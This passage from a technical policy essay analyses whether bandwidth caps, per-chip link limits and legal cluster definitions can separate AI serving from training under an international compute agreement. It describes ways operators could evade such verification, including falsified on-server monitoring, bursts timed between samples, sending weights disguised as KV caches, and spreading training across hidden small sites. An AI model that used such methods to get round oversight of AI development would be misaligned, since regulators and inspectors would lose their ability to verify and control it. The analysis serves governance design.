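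By that estimate, one busy rack would exceed the 1 MB/s cap that worked for a server with two chips. Image generation came close to the cap even in the test, peaking at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. A workable cap would have to depend on the number of chips in a group and what they produce. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the inspector start with a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second and negotiate a different limit if an operator shows it needs one.

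The monitoring software was also easy to fool because it ran on the servers it was checking, whose owner could have falsified the results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a separate prototype by Amodo that enforces limits on programmable network cards, which would be a step towards a more secure system. They also note that a developer could time short bursts of traffic to fall between samples, which were taken every 15 seconds. A hard limit in the network equipment would restrict those bursts whether or not anyone recorded them.

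Reinforcement learning may be harder to control than pretraining because so much of the work is inference. The cap would still make it hard to send complete new weights to the generators. A transfer of 1.6 TB, like the one Prime Intellect described for GLM-5, would take more than 18 days at 1 MB/s. But LoRA trains only a small set of additional weights, and an update a thousandth the size of the full model would take less than half an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list both reinforcement learning and LoRA as possible ways around a cap, but they didn't test either.

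The most important limitation is the size of the models. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and each server had 160 GB, so a serving replica fitted on one machine. Only requests, answers and other small messages had to cross the link during normal operation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production systems often use dozens of chips across many servers and divide models in several ways at once. They did not measure a production-size replica whose chips had to communicate between servers.

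## What those controls do when inference spans a rack or a pod

A cap on each server's external bandwidth avoids slowing inference only if every replica fits inside one server. DeepSeek-V3's 32-chip prefill group spans four servers and sends about 5 MB between them for every token. If each server could send only 1 MB/s, the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for their two-chip servers, the four together would process less than one token per second, and a 6,000-token prompt would take about two hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that the model's experts need 117 to 235 GB/s per chip, which is one to two million times each chip's share of a 1 MB/s cap split among eight chips.

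Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but the cap would block that too. In Meta's two-server deployment of Llama 3.1 405B, the first server sends the second 32.8 KB per token. A 1 MB/s link could carry the data for only about 30 tokens per second, while Meta reported about 5,000 tokens per second. An operator whose model spans several servers therefore needs a larger permitted group, which can also do more training.

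### How large the group has to be

Scher and Thiergart suggest making the group big enough for efficient inference "but not too much larger", and chose 128 H100s. Many current deployments would fit in a smaller group. Kimi K3 runs on 16 GB200s. SemiAnalysis's widest layouts for DeepSeek R1 used 36 or 44 chips for prefill and decode together, and each copy of GLM-5 in the reinforcement-learning run described earlier used 64. A 72-chip rack could hold any of these, but not the 128 H100s that Perplexity used to run DeepSeek-V3.

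An inspector might prefer a group of 36 chips to one of 72, since the smaller group can do only half as much training. But a rack's NVLink switches connect all 72 chips, so enforcing the smaller group would mean restricting traffic inside the NVLink network as well as at the edge of the rack. TPU pods are easier to divide, because optical switches already separate them into slices, but inspectors would have to make sure that the operator didn't change the switch settings between visits.

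*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to enforce a group size in the chips. One is the fixed set described earlier. The other is an adjustable cap, where each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with only a limited number of authenticated chips. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can change that number.

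Serving models across more chips strengthens the case for an adjustable cap on group size over a fixed one. A manufacturer that had fixed groups at eight H100s in 2024 would have produced hardware that can't hold DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. Groups of 72 would have avoided that problem but permanently allowed nine times as much computing in each. A regulator could raise an adjustable cap for operators that need it and lower it again if models shrink. But an attacker who can forge the regulator's instructions can raise it too. O'Gara and colleagues list the right group size and outside bandwidth among their open research questions.

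Scher and Thiergart also consider very small groups of chips, which would let a data centre show that it isn't serving large models. Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter doesn't fit on eight H100s, so a group of four couldn't run it efficiently. That argument is weaker now, because four chips with 288 GB each can hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about four times as many parameters.

### How much training fits inside one group

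The most training that a group can do in a given time is

operations = chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × time.

Xu and colleagues assume 40 percent of peak speed and 60 days when they estimate the size of a training cluster. With their 16-bit speed for a B200, a server of eight could do

8 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations.

The table extends this to other groups. Its totals are new calculations from Xu and colleagues' inputs, not their own estimates. The last column uses the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations required to train Llama 3.1 405B.

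| Permitted group | Operations in 60 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s (one server) | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.4 years | 167 years |
| 32 B200s | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.1 years | 42 years |
| 128 H100s (Scher and Thiergart's group) | 2.6 × 10²³ | 229 days | 24 years |
| 64 Ironwood TPUs (one cube) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 196 days | 20 years |
| 72 B200s (one rack) | 3.4 × 10²³ | 179 days | 19 years |
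| 9,216 Ironwood TPUs (one pod) | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 33 hours | 52 days |

These figures are rough. Training in eight-bit arithmetic could nearly double them, and a real group might fall short of 40 percent. Memory also limits what a small group can train. At the earlier estimate of 20 bytes per parameter, a rack has enough memory to train a model of about 650 billion parameters, and a full pod has enough for any model discussed so far.

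Moving from servers to racks weakens the proposal less than one might expect. A rack of 72 B200s can do about 30 percent more training than the 128 H100s that Scher and Thiergart had in mind in 2024, and would still need 19 years to do as much training as Llama 3.1 405B required.

Whether a rack is small enough depends on what the agreement prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, would set limits far below today's leading training runs. According to MIRI's summary, training runs above 10²² operations would require monitoring, post-training above 10²³ would be illegal, and so would any training above 10²⁴. A rack could pass the first threshold in less than two days, the second in 18 days and the third in six months, all without sending gradients outside the rack. Eight B200s would need 16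 days, 161 days and more than four years to pass the same thresholds.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a cap can't prevent small training runs inside a group. But a larger group allows larger runs. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, one rack could repeat the pretraining of Covenant-72B in about 86 days. Reinforcement learning can also fit inside a rack. In the third Qwen3-235B run by Chen and colleagues, the trainer and generator together used 56 chips, and later 72, so a cap at the edge of a 72-chip rack would not have affected that run.

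A full Ironwood pod, by contrast, could do more arithmetic in 60 days than Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model in 2024. Leading models don't necessarily take much more now. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. One Ironwood pod could do 10²⁶ operations in about four and a half months, so it has enough computing power to train any of those models.

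The disclosure doesn't give a figure for each model, and the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and argues that this is bad news for agreements that depend on tracking large amounts of computing. By the same argument, if developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, every permitted group in the table becomes as useful to them as one ten times its size.

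Anthropic used to treat 10²⁶ operations as the starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A pod could reach 10²⁵ operations in two weeks, while a rack would need almost five years.

Serving doesn't yet give operators a good reason to ask for a whole pod. The published examples on Ironwood use a few chips, and even Kimi K3 fits in a slice of 16 or 32 by Xu and colleagues' formula. A cube of 64 chips would give operators room to spread experts widely and could do slightly less training than an NVL72 rack. The danger is a rule that treats all the chips a manufacturer connects as one group. Google could also be serving Gemini on much larger slices. If so, it would have a good case for an exemption, and inspectors would need another way to check what those chips were doing.

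### Caches that cross the boundary

Even if serving groups are the right size, the cap works only if they send each other little besides text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not account for KV caching, and they say it is a big unknown whether some production systems break this assumption. Systems that separate prefill from decode can break it, and *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes that separation as the standard design for large-scale serving.

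Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own example, 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 at 10,000 tokens per second each, shows the size of the problem. Suppose all 72 do prefill, and another permitted group does the decoding. R1's cache is the same size as V3's, so the prefill group has to send

720,000 tokens per second × 70,272 bytes ≈ 50 GB/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated 1.4 MB/s for serving when counting only the text. Including the caches multiplies that by about 36,000. Their training estimate was 134 GB/s in each direction before rounding, so the caches shrink the gap between training and serving from a factor of roughly 100,000 to less than three.

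This is a demanding case. Half of the tokens in SemiAnalysis's test of R1 were output, and the same share here would give a flow of 25 GB/s. Newer models also have much smaller caches. At the same processing rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache of about 5 KB per token would produce 3.7 GB/s, and V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes would produce 0.6 GB/s. V4-Pro's gradients, exchanged every 10 seconds at two bytes each, would take 320 GB/s in each direction. Training would then again produce far more traffic than serving, nearly 90 times as much, but V4-Pro's cache traffic would still be thousands of times the 1 MB/s cap.

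Measurements on real servers support this. *Prefill-as-a-Service* tested six models on servers with eight H200s, using prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. A server produced between 0.8 and 60 gigabits of cache per second. The four hybrid models, in which only some layers keep a cache that grows with the prompt, never exceeded 8.3 gigabits per second. Even the lowest rate, about 100 MB/s, is a hundred times the proposed cap.

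Raising the cap to 100 MB/s per server would also allow low-communication training. A Covenant-72B participant could send its 2 GB update in 20 seconds instead of 33 minutes, and download the updates of 19 others in a little over six minutes. With 20 minutes of computation per round, its chips would be busy about three-quarters of the time.

The simplest solution is to keep prefill and decode in the same permitted group. SemiAnalysis's 36- and 44-chip layouts would fit inside one rack, and only text would need to leave it. The operator could no longer run prefill on different chips in another building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured the benefit of doing so for an internal model with a trillion parameters. Sending long prompts to a separate prefill cluster raised throughput by 54 percent compared with a uniform system, but only by about 15 percent at equal cost. Forgoing that 15 percent gain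 seems acceptable for a working control, at least under an agreement that already restricts AI development. The other drawback is that inspectors would have to permit groups of several dozen chips even if each phase could run on eight.

Inspectors could also use traffic direction. Caches travel only from prefill to decode, whereas conventional training requires each replica to receive the others' gradients. Scher and Thiergart already suggest separate limits on the data entering and leaving a group. A prefill group could have a fast outgoing link and a slow incoming one, and its decode group the reverse. Those two groups couldn't average their gradients, because the first would never receive the second's. But inspectors would have to check the whole layout, not just each link, because if group A can send to B, B to C, and C back to A, gradients can circulate among all three.

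Reinforcement learning gets around this solution more easily, because the weights travel one way and only the text of the attempts has to come back. At 1 MB/s, the 67 MB of text in a batch of the first Qwen3-235B run would take about a minute to return. The run's 64 training chips would fit in one rack. A one-way link of 50 GB/s, fast enough for R1's caches, could deliver all 805 GB of V4-Pro's weights in 16 seconds, and the volume of data alone wouldn't show whether the link was carrying caches or weights.

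Inspectors would have to look at the contents of the traffic to tell weights from caches. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe network taps, devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. A verifier can then rerun a logged prompt on separate chips and compare the output. In principle, it could recompute a sample of caches too. They also suggest that operators load weights through a server the verifier trusts, which would reveal a stream of new weights every few minutes. Both methods reduce the privacy that makes the cap attractive.

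The remaining choice is to keep the groups small and accept slower or more expensive serving. By SemiAnalysis's measurements, this would cost little for slow responses and a great deal at around 125 tokens per second per user. Governments that had agreed to halt large training runs might accept slower or more expensive serving. A company is unlikely to do so voluntarily while its competitors serve from racks.

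### Limits on each chip's links

The 2022 export rule showed a more basic problem with limiting the speed of each chip's links. Tightening such a limit slows the traffic that training and serving share long before it slows the exchange of gradients, which only training needs.

In Xu and colleagues' example, if a rule limited every chip to 50 GB/s, sending tokens to DeepSeek-V3's experts and back would take 2.3 milliseconds per layer in both training and prefill, instead of 0.13 at a GB200's 900 GB/s. The limit would still leave ample bandwidth for exchanging Llama 3.1 405B's gradients. A limit low enough to obstruct that exchange would also prevent any replica from running at a useful speed across more than one chip.

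Raising the bandwidth threshold wouldn't separate inference from training either, because tensor parallelism needs as much bandwidth for prefill as for training. A test based on link bandwidth would treat Google's serving chip, TPU 8i, the same as its training chip, TPU 8t. It would also treat an Ironwood chip in a four-chip host the same as one in a full pod, although the pod has more than two thousand times the host's computing power. Governments can still use link limits to make all large-scale AI more expensive for a rival, but not to allow sales of chips for inference while blocking their use for training.

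Adding delay would be no more selective. O'Gara and colleagues suggest slowing the responses of PCIe, the ordinary connection between a chip and its server's processor, so that owners can't easily use it to get around a limit on faster links. If a replica relied on PCIe in this way, the extra delay would hurt decode badly, while gradient exchanges could tolerate much more delay.

### Legal definitions of a cluster

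Agreements also need to define which chips count as one cluster. The definitions in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, part of MIRI's draft agreement on the website of a 2025 book, cover any set of chips or networked cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if any of three conditions holds:

- they are in the same physical location;
- the total bandwidth between separate hosts exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or about 3.1 GB/s;
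- they are networked to perform workloads together.

The article's examples include a GB200 NVL72, three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, and a pod of 32 of Google's older TPU v6e chips. By the same arithmetic, a single server of eight B200s is over the limit, since it is equivalent to about 18 H100s. The parties would have to register covered clusters and allow monitoring of what the clusters do.

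Under the first condition, two servers in the same building count together even if no cable joins them, so link speed makes no difference inside a data centre. The 25-gigabit test matters only for chips at separate sites, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the threshold was set below the speed of AI hardware but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The aim was to leave ordinary people alone while making it impractical to train a dangerous model across unregistered sites.

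Recent methods undermine that reasoning. Google's four-region training run used connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and serving can need far more. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates that with 32,000-token prompts, a site with 512 H200s would send its decode chips between 170 gigabits and 3.8 terabits of cache per second, depending on the model. So the speed test alone would miss a network of small sites training a model but catch a company serving one from two cities.

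The third condition does cover the training network, but inspectors can apply it only if they know what the chips are doing. As MIRI points out, someone hiding thousands of small sites could deny that any one of them was part of something larger. A MIRI researcher simulated such a network and proposed a second limit, which would also cover any cluster whose chips had more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the same as 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites.

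If only computing power counted, an unregistered site could hold 50 A100s. The memory limit lowers that to 16, because each chip has 80 GB. Each site then has less room for a large model, and the same number of chips must be spread across more sites, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers more to find.

The amended definition still leaves out some powerful serving. An isolated server with eight H200s would be exempt because it has half the computing power of 16 H100s and 1,128 GB of memory, yet NVIDIA offers a setup for running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one. Spreading a model over a rack would bring its operator under the agreement. Wider serving therefore doesn't open a loophole in this kind of definition, but more of the clusters inspectors have to monitor will be doing ordinary commercial inference, and inspectors need a reliable way to confirm that.

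### Which controls withstand which changes

The three kinds of control have different effects because each depends on a different measure. In the table, the permitted group has a bandwidth cap at its edge, and the definition of a cluster is MIRI's amended one.

| Change | Limit on each chip's links | Permitted group with a cap | Cluster definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica uses a rack | Doesn't restrict group size | Holds against the largest runs, but allows more training inside | Holds, with more serving to monitor |
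| One replica uses a whole pod | Doesn't restrict group size | Fails, because a pod can train a leading model alone | Holds, with more serving to monitor |
| Serving needs as much bandwidth per chip as training | Fails to separate them | Holds, because links inside the group stay fast | Holds |
| Serving needs shorter delays than training | No effect | Holds if each replica stays in one group | Holds |
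| Serving groups exchange KV caches | Little effect | Fails unless both phases share a group | Holds; the phases count as one cluster |
| Training groups synchronise less often | Gradients already fit within the limit | Weakens, most of all for small models | Depends on finding hidden sites |

The cap and the definition could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A definition based on computing power and memory can identify the racks and pods that deserve attention, and a cap can then show that the racks aren't working together on one large run. Neither shows what happens inside a single rack, which inspectors would also have to check under thresholds as low as MIRI's. To catch illegal post-training, they would have to check at least every few weeks, since a rack can pass 10²³ operations in 18 days.
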